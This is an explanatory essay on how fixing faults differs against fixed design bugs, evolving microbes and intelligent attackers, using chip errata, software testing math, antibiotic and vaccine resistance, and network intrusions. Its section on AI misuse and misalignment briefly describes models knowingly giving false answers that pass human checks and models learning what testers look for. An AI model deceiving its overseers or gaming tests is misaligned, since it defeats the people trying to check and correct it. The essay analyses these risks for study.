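# How correcting faults differs against fixed bugs, blind evolution and intelligent attackers

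## What a correction race is and the three kinds of opponent

In a correction race, people try to find and repair harmful faults faster than those faults appear or are discovered by someone who exploits them. Chip makers run such races against errors in their designs, doctors against infections that stop responding to treatment, and companies against intruders in their networks. The defender's work looks similar in each case, but the opponents differ greatly, so a method that beats one may do little against another. This now matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI), where many people expect developers to find and fix problems as they appear.

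In June 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor at Lynchburg College, noticed inconsistencies in his calculations on prime numbers. He had recently added a computer with an Intel Pentium processor to his group of machines, and he needed until October to rule out his own programs and the other hardware. The cause was a table that the processor consulted when it divided. Five entries never reached the equipment that printed the chip's pattern, so five cells held a 0 instead of a 2. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave about 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382. Every affected chip always made the same error with the same numbers, until someone replaced the chip or wrote software that avoided the bad cells. In December 1994 Intel offered a new processor to any owner who asked, and it took a charge of $475 million.

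Bacteria, by contrast, can become resistant to the drugs used against them. *Evolution of Multi-Resistance to Vancomycin, Daptomycin, and Linezolid in Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus* (Chen, Huang and Shie, 2020) describes a patient with MRSA, a form of the common bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists methicillin and related antibiotics. The infection stayed in the patient's blood for 1,356 days, more than three and a half years, through several failed courses of treatment. The researchers sequenced the genomes of 32 successive blood samples, which showed growing resistance to the three drugs in the title. *Rapid resistance development to three antistaphylococcal therapies in antibiotic-tolerant staphylococcus aureus bacteremia* (Miller, Monk and colleagues, 2021) reports an MRSA infection that was at first susceptible to nearly every antibiotic outside the methicillin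 family but rapidly became resistant to three of the main treatments. The strain was antibiotic-tolerant, meaning its cells were unusually good at surviving drugs that laboratory tests still rated as effective against it. Each report concerns one patient, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

*Ongoing SonicWall Secure Mobile Access (SMA) Exploitation Campaign using the OVERSTEP Backdoor* (Goddard, Work and Andonov, 2025), a report by Google's threat analysts, describes an intelligent attacker, a group that broke into SonicWall appliances, the devices staff use to connect to an office network from outside. The manufacturer had retired the model, but the owners had installed every security update. The analysts concluded with high confidence that the group was using passwords, and the secret values that generate one-time login codes, stolen in earlier break-ins. In the intrusion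 they studied most closely, network records suggest a theft as early as January 2025. The group came back in June, logged in as an administrator and installed a hidden program that deleted its own traces from the logs. The group was probably after money, though The Record, a news outlet, reported that a Google spokesperson said the company lacked the data to determine its motives.

### The steps of the race, and what keeping up means

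A correction race has four steps. A fault exists, someone notices it, someone makes a repair, and the repair reaches every copy in use. In the chip, the fault is a wrong table. In the infection, the fault is that the drug fails to kill some variant of the bacterium, and the repair is a different drug or a combination of drugs. In the network, the fault is a vulnerability, which an attacker can use to make a system do what it should not.

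Any step in a correction can be delayed. Intel had reportedly found the division error by June 1994 and begun to fix it, but the company disclosed nothing and recalled nothing, so its customers gained little from the early discovery. In the SonicWall intrusions, the attackers deleted log entries to make their activity harder to notice. Getting a finished fix onto every affected system can also take a long time. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, released a fix on May 13, 2026 for a flaw in GlobalProtect, its product for remote connections to company networks. According to SC Media's *Qilin exploits Palo Alto Networks GlobalProtect VPN firewalls*, criminals were using the flaw in June to plant ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The same article reports that more than 167,000 GlobalProtect portals were exposed to the internet and that nobody could say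 how many had the fix. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs have been exploiting Palo Alto GlobalProtect VPN flaw since June* (2026) describes gangs still exploiting the flaw in October.

Even patching every machine would not have been enough, because an attacker who opened a connection before the update could keep it afterwards. The security firm ReliaQuest therefore advised customers to end all active sessions after patching and to look for connections they could not explain. When an opponent can leave something behind, the repair has to deal with the consequences of the fault as well as the fault itself.

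A defender is keeping up when the harm from uncorrected faults stays level or falls. This is a weaker demand than having no faults, and it differs from counting repairs. For each uncorrected fault, let *n* be the number of copies that still contain it, *e* how often a copy meets the conditions that set the fault off, and *d* the damage each time. The harm over some period is then the sum over all open faults:

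H = n₁e₁d₁ + n₂e₂d₂ + n₃e₃d₃ + …

Repairs reduce *n* as they spread, and new faults add terms. A team that fixes a hundred faults a month can therefore still fall behind if the one it missed starts causing failures a thousand times as often.

Much of the difference between opponents lies in *e*. Byte magazine estimated that a faulty Pentium would get about one in nine billion divisions wrong if the numbers were random. But anyone who wanted a wrong answer could get one every time by entering the two numbers given above. The chip and its fault are the same in both cases, but in the second someone chooses the inputs deliberately.

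### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

Computer scientists describe this contrast as the difference between programming Murphy's computer, the everyday task, and programming Satan's, which means writing a program for a network where a hostile opponent can alter messages at will. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Anderson and Needham used this opponent to explain why experts kept finding errors in cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of coded messages by which, for example, two machines on a network establish each other's identity. A protocol may consist of only two to five messages, yet an error in one published protocol went unnoticed for twelve years, and an error in another, which Needham had co-designed, for seventeen. Because of the opponent, the network may give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

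They did not define Murphy's computer, whose name recalls the saying that whatever can go wrong will. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, explained that a program for Murphy's computer has to work despite random errors and mistakes, while a program for Satan's has to work against an intelligent and malicious adversary who keeps trying to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time.

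One of Anderson and Needham's examples shows how much a deliberate attack can differ from random damage. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to work at night while its central computers were busy, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number beside it. A man with a card-encoding machine put someone else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money, then taught others to do the same. He didn't need to break the encryption. Random damage to a magnetic strip would almost never turn one valid account number into another and leave the PIN intact, so the bank could have tested its cards against wear and misreadings for years without finding the problem. After at least two criminal trials and some bad publicity, the bank began checking every withdrawal online.

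Anderson and Needham hoped that lessons from Satan's computer would help people to program Murphy's. This is plausible, because a design that survives deliberate sabotage will often survive accidents too. The bank's cards are a warning against assuming that a system with a good record against accidents is also safe against thieves.

Evolution falls between Murphy and Satan. Mutations are random with respect to what the bacterium needs, and in that way they resemble Murphy's faults. But a drug kills the susceptible cells and spares any whose mutations happen to protect them, and the survivors multiply. Biologists use the term selection pressure for a condition that makes some variants survive or spread more than others. Under this pressure, failures accumulate exactly where the defender has acted, as they would with Satan but not with Murphy. Unlike Satan, however, a bacterium cannot prepare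 for a drug that doctors have not yet tried, though a mutation that defeats today's drug may by chance also defeat next month's.

An older pair of terms also leaves out blind evolution. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) discusses the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who spent part of the Second World War trying to predict the movements of enemy pilots for anti-aircraft guns. Wiener distinguished an "Augustinian" devil, who cannot change the rules, from a "Manichean" one, who bluffs and changes strategy in order to win. He thought nature could be the Augustinian kind, because its laws are hard to find but nobody changes them to thwart the physicist. That description fits physics well enough, but an infection under treatment is also part of nature, and doctors' remedies change what they face next even though the infection doesn't plan.

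### Three properties that sort the opponents

Three properties describe an opponent more usefully than two names do: whether it changes in response to a fix, whether it can look ahead, and whether it can learn what the defender is doing. Two names are too few because an opponent can have some of these properties without the others.

| Opponent | Changes in response to a fix? | Looks ahead? | Learns what the defender is doing? |
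|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed design fault (the Pentium's table) | No | No | No |
| Blind evolution (MRSA under treatment) | Yes, through selection over generations | No | No, although the survivors reflect past treatment |
| Intelligent attacker (the SonicWall intruders) | Yes, by choice | Yes | Yes, by observation |

Whether repairs add up depends on whether the opponent responds to them. An error in a table doesn't respond, so once corrected it stays corrected. If engineers introduce no new errors, the number remaining can only fall, and engineers call the resulting drop in a system's failure rate "reliability growth". When the opponent does respond, a repair may eventually stop working, and the defender may have to keep producing new ones just to keep harm from rising.

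An opponent with foresight can act now to gain an advantage later. The SonicWall intruders apparently stole passwords months before they used them, and the theft was useful because the passwords still worked after the update. Blind evolution cannot prepare this way, so a trait that harms a bacterium today does not spread just because it would be useful after doctors change the prescription. This gives the defender an opening that a planning opponent would try to close.

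Learning about the defence is the property most easily confused with simply responding to it. A resistant population of cells is shaped by the drugs it has met, but only through exposure, as each drug kills the susceptible cells. An attacker can study a defence before testing it. Goddard and colleagues saw their intruders export the appliance's settings and later load settings that included new access rules for the group's own addresses, which suggests that the intruders edited the file elsewhere to secure their way back. Such an attacker can also find a fault before the defender does and use it before any patch exists.

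These properties belong to whatever turns a fault into harm, and the fault itself may have none of them. The GlobalProtect flaw was as inert as the Pentium's table. The firewalls accepted login cookies without properly checking them, and would have kept doing so whether or not anyone noticed. Correcting the flaw became a race against intelligent attackers because criminals tried to exploit it. The three categories also simplify real cases, since attackers vary in patience and skill, and many only repeat a method that somebody else worked out.

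Each row of the table adds properties to those in the row above, but a new opponent may not match any row. It might learn a lot about the defence but plan very little, or change through selection in some respects and by calculation in others.

### AI misuse and AI misalignment

AI misuse is harm that people cause by using an AI system for their own ends. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind research plan, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) add that the user intentionally gives the harmful instruction, against the developer's wishes. Their example is a hacker who uses an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure.

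An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. Shah and colleagues use a narrower sense, in which the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for instance by giving confident answers that it knows are false but that pass human checking. They class harm that a system causes unknowingly as a mistake, such as overloading a power line that it did not know needed maintenance.

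Shah and colleagues' classification is close to the distinction between Murphy and Satan. They write that the user is an adversary in misuse and the AI is an adversary in misalignment. A mistake involves no adversary, and they expect standard safety engineering to work about as well on it as it does on human error. But calling the AI an adversary doesn't settle what kind of race misalignment is, because they use "knowingly" very broadly. It covers a bias that the model has learned as a sort of instinct, and cases where training has taught the model to believe that a harmful action is good. What happens after a repair may be very different for an instinctive bias than for a deliberate deception.

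Misalignment and misuse are also linked. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that a highly capable system that faithfully does what people want would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. If they are right about current techniques, a repair in the race against misalignment can add to the harm from misuse.

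The DeepMind plan includes correcting problems as they arise. Shah and colleagues assume that AI abilities will not leap far ahead in a single step, which would let developers test their methods as they go and catch wrong assumptions in time. But they also find it plausible that AI systems will speed up AI research so much that people have very little calendar time to notice and react. For harms severe enough to damage humanity significantly, they say that developers cannot wait to see them happen before deciding what to do. Developers who keep up with such harms on average may still lose the race, because *d* is so large that a single event outweighs a long run of successful repairs.

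So it matters which race each problem resembles. For misuse, that depends on what people do after a developer blocks one way of getting harmful help, and on how much they can find out about the block. For misalignment, it depends on whether an unwanted behaviour stays gone after developers train against it, training favours variants that the tests miss, or the model itself works out what the testers are looking for.

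## Fixed design faults and how testing uses them up

A fixed design fault does not change in response to repairs, so a company that tests its product, repairs whatever fails and tests again should see fewer and fewer failures. It usually does, but in large systems the improvement soon becomes very slow. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) explained why with a fairly short mathematical argument in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software*.

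### From one bug to many

Suppose that a program has a single bug, which affects a share E of the inputs that the program might receive. A tester picks inputs at random. Each test misses the bug with probability 1 − E, so the bug survives t tests with probability (1 − E)^t, which for small E is very close to

p = e^(−Et)

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not the *e* in the harm formula above. A bug that affects one input in 1,000 has a 37% chance of going undetected in 1,000 tests, but less than one chance in 20,000 of going undetected in 10,000. The Pentium division error was far rarer. Byte estimated that it caused one wrong answer in nine billion random divisions. At that rate, a tester who ran a billion divisions had about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would have needed about 41 billion for a 99% chance of catching the error.

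In a system with thousands of bugs, E varies greatly among bugs, and the failures from all of them add up. N is the number of bugs left after t tests, and F is the share of tests that fail at that point. Brady and colleagues assume that testers trace every failure to its bug and repair it, so each further test lowers N by F on average.

Now consider the quantity N + Ft. Before any testing it equals N₀, the number of bugs at the start. One more test lowers N by F, and because t has gone up by one it also adds F to the second term, so these changes cancel. But F itself has fallen slightly, since fewer bugs remain to cause failures, and the total therefore goes down. It follows that Ft can never exceed N₀, so there is some constant k, smaller than N₀, for which

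F ≤ k/t

Brady and colleagues argue that a large system stays close to this limit over a very wide range of t. The range begins once testers have run many more tests than there were bugs, and ends when they have tried a large share of all possible inputs, which nobody does with a large program. In this range, F ≈ k/t, and adding up the repairs gives N ≈ N₀ − k ln t, where ln is the natural logarithm.

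The reason is easier to see by asking which bugs still cause trouble after t tests. Those with E far above 1/t are almost certainly gone. Those with E far below 1/t are nearly all still there but hardly ever cause a failure. Most failures therefore come from bugs with E somewhere near 1/t. Ten times as much testing clears these out and leaves bugs that are ten times as rare, and if there are about as many of them, the failure rate drops to a tenth. This works exactly if the number of bugs between E and E + dE is (k/E)dE, which puts the same number of bugs in every tenfold band of rarity. Each bug adds E·e^(−Et) to the expected failure rate, so over all values of E the total is

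F = ∫ (k/E) · E · e^(−Et) dE = k ∫ e^(−Et) dE = k/t

The result depends on bugs ranging widely in rarity. A program with a million equally rare bugs, all with the same E, would improve exponentially, just as a program with one bug would. A large system is likely to have bugs with a wide spread of rarity, but only data from real systems can confirm this.

If k = 100, the failure rate after 10,000 tests is 100/10,000, or one failure per 100 tests. After 100,000 tests it is one per 1,000. In between, the testers remove 100 × ln 10, or about 230 bugs, at roughly 390 tests each. The next tenfold improvement takes another 900,000 tests and again removes about 230 bugs. Each bug now takes roughly 3,900 tests, ten times as many as before, and each repair lowers the failure rate by only a tenth as much.

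The average time between failures is t/k, so it grows only in proportion to the testing. Engineers already had a rule of thumb that software needs at least 10,000 hours of testing to run for 10,000 hours between failures, and Brady and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to do better. That much testing is practical for many products. But *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives aircraft flight control as a case where the requirement can be one failure in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so even a thousand copies running day and night would need more than a century to complete that much testing.

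### The evidence from IBM

The best-known data come from a 1984 study by E. N. Adams of faults in nine large IBM software products. Adams estimated the average time each fault would take to cause a failure and sorted the faults into eight classes. The first two columns below give the results for the first product, as reprinted by Littlewood, with the times converted to years. Dividing each class's share of faults by its time gives the share of failures that class would cause if nobody repaired anything.

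| Average time for a fault to show itself | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 1.6 years | 0.7% | 42.5% |

Fewer than 2% of the faults would cause about two thirds of the failures, while the rarest third would cause less than 1%. The other eight products show much the same pattern. This is why software can contain a huge number of faults and still work acceptably. Littlewood (2005), in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, estimated that Windows XP had more than a million faults but ran for about 3,000 hours between failures, up from about 300 hours for the smaller Windows 95 and 98.

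The two rarest classes hold nearly equal shares of the bugs, roughly as k/t requires. Among the more common classes the shares change much faster, and Brady and colleagues note that the data follow a steeper curve there. In that region each rarer class holds more bugs than the one before it, so the failure rate falls more slowly than 1/t.

In Littlewood's figures for a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, from 6,380 to 74,364 seconds, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds. A team that had calculated k at the 40th failure and relied on it would have expected more than three times the reliability it got. Both this example and the IBM data support the general claim of diminishing returns more strongly than they support the exact formula.

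An experiment reported in *Software reliability* comes closer to the formula. The researchers ran software repeatedly on independently generated inputs and found that the failure rates of individual errors varied widely. As they corrected errors, the logarithm of the overall failure rate fell almost in a straight line. The formulas for F and N also imply a straight line. With k = 100, every 230 corrections should cut the failure rate by a factor of ten.

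### Why a new use brings the failures back

Testing removes the bugs that the tests set off and leaves nearly all the others. Suppose that the system with k = 100 has a feature that only one test in 1,000 touches. After 100,000 tests, the system fails once in 1,000 tests, but the feature has been tested only 100 times. If the feature's k is 10, it fails once in every ten uses. The testers barely notice, because it causes only one failure in 10,000 tests. A customer who uses the system mainly for that feature will find it a hundred times less reliable than the testers reported.

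Rarely used code is also rarely tested, and Brady and colleagues show that these effects cancel, so a bug in an obscure feature adds as much to the measured failure rate as one in a popular feature. They say this matches their experience of software development, in which a debugging team soon finds little more, and then a different tester quickly finds several important bugs. They recommend that testers with different habits work in parallel rather than take turns, because each will then find bugs more often.

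For the same reason, the number of bugs testers find is a poor guide to the number customers will encounter. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe a study of two releases of a large commercial system with several hundred modules. Nearly all the faults found before release were in modules that then caused almost no trouble in use. Testers had probably worked hard on those modules and neglected others, although the study had no data on testing effort to confirm this.

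The k/t model assumes both that tests resemble real use and that repairs work, but some repairs do nothing and others introduce new bugs. The mathematics changes little if only 85% of the expected improvement happens, and developers can rerun old tests automatically to catch new errors in the parts they have already tested. Littlewood is more worried about safety-critical systems, because there is no limit to how much harm a single bad repair might do. He says the cautious approach is to treat the program as new after each repair and count only the time it has run without failure since. After x hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another x hours is then only about even.

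The model also assumes that the system stays the same apart from repairs. Lehman (1985) observed that users keep asking for improvements and new functions before and after a program enters service, and that this maintenance typically takes up as much as 70% of all the work ever done on it. New code starts out untested. Even when developers build a program mostly from older, well-tested components, the new parts soon account for most of the failures.

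### Errors in chips

Engineers call a design fault in a chip an erratum, and manufacturers publish lists of errata for each product. According to Intel (2023), hardware and software designers must assume that every processor of a given stepping, or revision, has all the errata documented for that stepping. *SPECS* (Hicks, Sturton and colleagues, 2015) counted 129 known bugs in Intel's list for its Core 2 Duo family.

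*RemembERR* (Solt, Jattke and Razavi, 2022) combined the lists in one database. It drew on 2,563 entries that Intel and AMD published between 2008 and 2022, covering Intel's first twelve generations of Core processors and AMD's families since 2008. Many entries were duplicates, either within one list or across the lists of several products. Merging them left 1,128 distinct errata, 743 from Intel and 385 from AMD. Later designs often reuse parts of earlier ones, and some errata lasted through 11 generations. The manufacturers suggested no workaround for 35.9% of Intel's errata and 28.1% of AMD's.

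The database also shows why such errors get past testing. Almost half (49%) appear only when two or more different kinds of trigger occur together, for example a change to a configuration setting and a change in the chip's power state. If two triggers were independent and each were present in one test in 10,000, both would be present in only one test in 100 million. More than two thirds of the errata arise either inside virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical chip) or in a special mode for managing the system. Many test programs cover virtual machines poorly.

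Intel's list of errata for its tenth-generation Core processors grew more slowly over time, as expected. Intel (2024) added seven errata in 2021 and three in 2022, and was still adding them in 2023. But engineers may also have looked less hard at an ageing product, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how many errors remain.

AMD (2025) listed 37 errata for its EPYC 9005 series of server processors, 11 of them added between January and March 2025. The first six are all marked "No fix planned". Most of these six are minor, such as a storage device that may run at a lower speed or a monitoring tool that may report the wrong number. AMD expects one of them to have no effect, because software should never create the conditions that trigger it. That is a reasonable answer if the fault could only be triggered by accident, but much less so if an attacker writes software to create those conditions.

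### How manufacturers repair a chip

Chip makers can correct some errors in processors that they have already sold. *Patching Processor Design Errors* (Narayanasamy, Carneal and Calder, 2006) describes the main methods. A modern processor uses stored code, called microcode, to break complicated instructions into smaller steps. If an error lies in one instruction, the manufacturer can send out corrected microcode, which the computer loads each time it starts. The processor then runs the correction every time it executes that instruction, even if the error arises only in very rare circumstances, which can slow it down considerably.

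A cruder method is to switch off the feature that triggers the error. Computers could avoid one Pentium 4 error by disabling prefetching, which fetches data before a program needs it. Computers with AMD's 64-bit chips had to disable a power-saving feature because of another error. The chip then gives correct results, but it is slower or less efficient than the one customers paid for.

Programmers can sometimes use ordinary software to work around a processor error. The computer maker DEC controlled both the operating system and the compilers, the tools that turn programs into machine instructions, for its processors. It could therefore make sure that certain sequences of instructions never occurred. This is much harder for a mainstream processor, whose owners use many operating systems and compilers. AMD's workaround for one erratum in the EPYC list is for system software to leave a particular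 block of memory unused.

When none of this is enough, the manufacturer can produce a new revision of the chip. Engineers have to correct the design and buy new masks, the patterns used to print the circuits, and sales may stop in the meantime. A new revision can fix errors that patches can't fix, but it may also contain new ones. People who already own the old chip benefit only if the manufacturer replaces it.

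The Pentium division error was so expensive because it required replacing processors. Narayanasamy and colleagues contrast its cost of about $475 million with a later recall of only 3,000 AMD Opteron processors, which could also produce wrong results in some calculations.

They proposed building a repair mechanism into every chip before anyone knew which errors it would have to fix. A small programmable circuit would watch for the combination of signals that precedes a known error, and apply a correction only when that combination appeared. From the published errata of two processor families, they estimated that this could deal with 78% of the errors in AMD's 64-bit chips and 69% of those in the Pentium 4 without disabling anything. These estimates were based on descriptions of the errors, not results from a working chip. The mechanism could not fix some faults, such as voltages that did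 not meet the specification.

### How the race can still be lost

Testing can use up the faults in one design, but manufacturers keep releasing new designs. Narayanasamy and colleagues found that many of the Pentium 4's 109 errata came from functions that were new at the time: 12 from running two streams of instructions on one core, 9 from support for virtual machines and 12 from the move to 64-bit computing. The chip maker may test as well as ever and still ship more errors with each new design, because the little-tested part of the design keeps growing.

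Testing may also get worse. Luu, an engineer who once worked for a competitor of Intel, argued in *We saw some really bad Intel CPU bugs in 2015* that chips were becoming harder to test just as Intel appeared to be cutting back on testing. Several people who described themselves as former Intel employees told him that managers began pushing for faster work around 2013. Luu could not confirm the most detailed account through anyone he knew personally, and one blog post is not enough evidence to show how the error rate changed. But the pressure he describes would affect any company whose rivals release products faster.

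Repairs also have to reach the copies in use. Luu points out that many devices will never receive a patch, so a security flaw in their hardware stays open for as long as anyone uses them. The same applies to an AI model that people have downloaded, if its developer can't update their copies. Owners of an old chip may struggle even to learn what is wrong with it, because Intel reserves the right to remove errata from the public list once it stops selling that revision, and to provide them only on request.

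Selling more copies can also increase the total harm. If a manufacturer cuts the failure rate of each copy to a tenth but sells twenty times as many, customers suffer twice as many failures in total. The failure rate can jump if someone starts deliberately looking for a rare fault. Hicks and colleagues judged that 28 of 301 AMD errata could let ordinary software read or control parts of the processor that it shouldn't have access to.

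Whether the failure rate keeps falling towards zero therefore depends on how fast new faults arrive. Littlewood looked at a system in regular use whose failure rate was levelling off at about one per 100 hours, and could not tell whether it would fall further or settle where new faults balanced repairs. Brady and colleagues analysed the second case for living populations, in which mutation keeps adding defects. The failure rate there is k/t plus a constant that further selection cannot remove.

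## Blind evolution and how resistance arises

Treating an infection changes the mix of bacteria that remain, because those that resist the treatment are more likely to survive, whereas correcting one error in a chip leaves the other errors as they were.

Bacteria copy their DNA each time they divide, and occasionally they make errors, called mutations. Most mutations are useless or harmful, but a few happen to protect the cell against a particular drug, for instance by altering the molecule that the drug attaches to. They arise whether or not anyone is using the drug. When a doctor gives the drug, the protected cells survive and take over the space and food the others were using. Their descendants inherit the protection, so the whole infection may become resistant, and other people can then catch it. Something similar can happen wherever a process copies some variants more than others, which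 may include the training of AI models.

Penicillin is the classic case of resistance. Kennedy and Read (2018), in *Why the evolution of vaccine resistance is less of a concern*, recount that in 1940, before doctors could prescribe the drug, researchers found that some bacteria had an enzyme that destroys it. Penicillin was widely available by 1946, and by 1948 most *Staphylococcus aureus* samples from a British hospital were resistant. Chemists developed forms of penicillin that withstand the enzyme, such as methicillin, but resistance to those followed too, including in the methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* known as MRSA.

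### One drug or two

Suppose that an infection contains 10¹⁰ (ten billion) bacteria, and that each has a 10⁻⁸ chance (one in 100 million) of carrying a mutation that protects it against drug A. These are round numbers for illustration only. The expected number of resistant cells is

10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁸ = 100

so drug A alone will almost certainly leave survivors. Now suppose that resistance to drug B is equally rare, and that cells resistant to A are no more likely than others to resist B. The expected number of cells that resist both is

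10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁶

Only about one such infection in a million would contain any cells resistant to both drugs, so a doctor who gives both at once will very likely kill every cell.

This advantage disappears if the doctor gives drug A first and switches to drug B only after A fails. The 100 survivors grow back to 10¹⁰ cells, all resistant to A, and about 100 of these will also resist B. Giving the drugs in turn rather than together therefore raises the chance of double resistance from one in a million to almost certain. The MRSA infection that Chen and colleagues followed likewise grew more resistant over successive courses of treatment.

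The calculation also fails if one mutation can protect against both drugs, for example by keeping many kinds of molecule out of the cell. If one in 100 of the cells that resist A also resisted B for this reason, the infection would contain one doubly resistant cell on average, a million times the earlier figure.

Bacteria can also pass genes to one another, so a cell may acquire resistance without a rare mutation. If the DNA it receives carries resistance to both drugs, a single transfer is enough. Kennedy and Read (2017) note in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?* that researchers don't consider gene transfer important for drug resistance in tuberculosis or in viruses. This may partly explain why drug combinations have worked well against tuberculosis and HIV. But patients have to keep taking all the drugs. Resistance arises rapidly in people with HIV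 who don't follow their treatment strictly (Kennedy and Read, 2017).

### Why vaccines last longer than drugs

Resistance to most drugs appeared soon after their introduction, but most human vaccines still work after decades or longer. Smallpox died out before any strain emerged that could spread among vaccinated people. This difference is surprising because vaccines, like drugs, suppress microbes very strongly and so should create strong selection pressure for resistance. Kennedy and Read attribute the difference to when vaccines act and how many parts of the microbe they target.

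Doctors usually give a drug after a patient falls ill, when the microbes are already numerous and varied. A vaccinated person's immune system attacks them much earlier. In experiments on primates, measles vaccination cut the amount of virus at least a thousandfold, and in rodents tuberculosis vaccination cut the peak number of bacteria by a factor of 100 to 100,000. If a vaccine holds an infection to 10⁷ cells instead of 10¹⁰, the expected number of cells with a given one-in-100-million mutation falls from 100 to 0.1.

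Acting early also makes it harder for partial resistance to spread. A patient who starts treatment late is often already infectious, so a microbe that survives the drug for a few extra days has more time to reach someone else. In a vaccinated person, a slightly resistant microbe may never become numerous enough to spread.

A drug often blocks one step in one chemical process, while a vaccine usually prompts the immune system to recognise many parts of a microbe and so works more like a combination of drugs. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person may have about 100 different antibodies against the tetanus toxin, and the set differs from person to person. A mutant that escapes one person's antibodies may therefore die in the next person.

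Some evidence for this explanation comes from drugs used more like vaccines, and antibodies used more like drugs. HIV routinely becomes resistant to the drug zidovudine when infected patients take it alone. But when health workers took it straight after possible exposure, their risk of infection fell to a fifth. In the laboratory, the measles virus can escape a single type of antibody, although it has never escaped the vaccine. This suggests that the vaccine doesn't succeed simply because the virus is unable to change.

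The comparison has weaknesses. Vaccine developers may have succeeded mainly against microbes that change little, and vaccines have been hard to make for highly variable ones such as HIV and the malaria parasite. Manufacturers have to update the influenza vaccine regularly because the virus keeps changing, which it would do even if nobody were vaccinated. Kennedy and Read also count resistance only when a microbe changes in a way that overcomes a treatment that used to work, so they exclude cases where a vaccine covers only some existing strains and the others become more common.

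### The vaccines that microbes have escaped

Microbes have evolved resistance to some vaccines, which Kennedy and Read argue acted too late or on too few targets. Vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral infection that causes tumours in chickens, kept birds healthy but did not stop the virus from multiplying in them and spreading. The virus evolved in ways that undermined two generations of these vaccines.

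Nearly all the protection from the hepatitis B vaccine depends on the immune system recognising a structure of only nine amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and any one of several mutations can alter this structure enough for the virus to escape. An early pneumococcal vaccine targeted the outer coatings of 7 of the more than 90 types of pneumococcus, a bacterium that can cause serious infections of the blood and other organs. One of those seven types escaped by exchanging genes with a type that the vaccine did not cover, which gave it a different coating.

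Newer whooping cough vaccines have both weaknesses. They protect against illness but may not prevent infection, and they contain fewer of the bacterium's proteins than the older vaccine did. Strains that lack one of those proteins, pertactin, have become more common in several countries. Doctors find them more than twice as often in vaccinated patients as in unvaccinated ones.

It is easier to see what a vaccine lacked after it has failed than to predict the failure. In 2017 Kennedy and Read attributed vaccine resistance in *Yersinia ruckeri*, a bacterium that infects farmed fish, to single mutations that removed the tail it swims with. A year later they reported that experiments had given mixed results on whether the tailless form resists vaccines. Almost all the protection from vaccination comes from antibodies against the bacterium's cell wall, which may be the same with or without the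 tail.

Even where resistance seems to have evolved, vaccination has usually kept most of its benefits. Kennedy and Read reviewed six suspected cases in 2018, three in people and three in farm animals. One supposedly resistant strain of hepatitis B could not infect vaccinated chimpanzees. A new pneumococcal vaccine that covered six more types prevented about 30,000 additional cases of serious disease in its first three years. Vaccinated chickens infected with resistant Marek's virus still did better than unvaccinated chickens infected with the older virus.

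The Marek's strains that spread despite vaccination also cause more severe disease in unvaccinated birds. Farmers can deal with this by vaccinating every bird, but a similar change in a human disease would be much more dangerous, because no country can vaccinate everyone.

### Planning ahead of cells that cannot plan

Cancer cells also evolve resistance. *Optimizing Cancer Treatment Using Game Theory* (Staňková, Brown and colleagues, 2018) describes treatment as a game between a physician and a tumour. The cells inherit their degree of resistance rather than choosing it, and those best suited to the current treatment leave the most descendants. But the physician can often predict how this will change the tumour and choose a treatment accordingly.

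Treatment is a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, because the physician moves first and the cells adapt only to treatment already applied.

Physicians lose this advantage when they repeat one treatment until it fails. In cancer that has spread, they commonly give a drug at the highest dose that patients can tolerate and change it only if the side effects become unacceptable or the tumour grows again. Because the treatment stays the same, cells that adapt to it one month are still adapted to it the next, and by the time the physician changes the drug, he or she is reacting to cells that have already adapted. Staňková and colleagues compare this to playing only scissors because the opponent mostly plays paper, which works until the opponent switches to rock.

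A made-up example shows what a physician can gain by looking ahead. The physician gives a full or a moderate dose, and the tumour ends up mostly sensitive or mostly resistant to the drug. The scores, out of ten, show how well the patient does.

| | Mostly sensitive tumour | Mostly resistant tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 8 | 3 |
| Moderate dose | 6 | 1 |

Suppose the full dose favours resistant cells, while the moderate dose favours sensitive ones because resistance slows a cell's growth. A physician who considers only the tumour's present state will always prefer the full dose, because it scores 8 rather than 6 against a sensitive tumour and 3 rather than 1 against a resistant one. The tumour then becomes resistant, and the patient ends up with a score of 3. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If the physician lowered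 the dose and the tumour stayed resistant, the score would fall to 1.

A physician who looks ahead compares the full dose, which leads to a resistant tumour and a payoff of 3, with the moderate dose, which leaves the tumour sensitive and gives a payoff of 6. Choosing the moderate dose leads to the Stackelberg equilibrium, the best outcome the leader can reach given how the follower will respond. The physician gives up the payoff of 8 from using the full dose on a sensitive tumour because the tumour would then become resistant.

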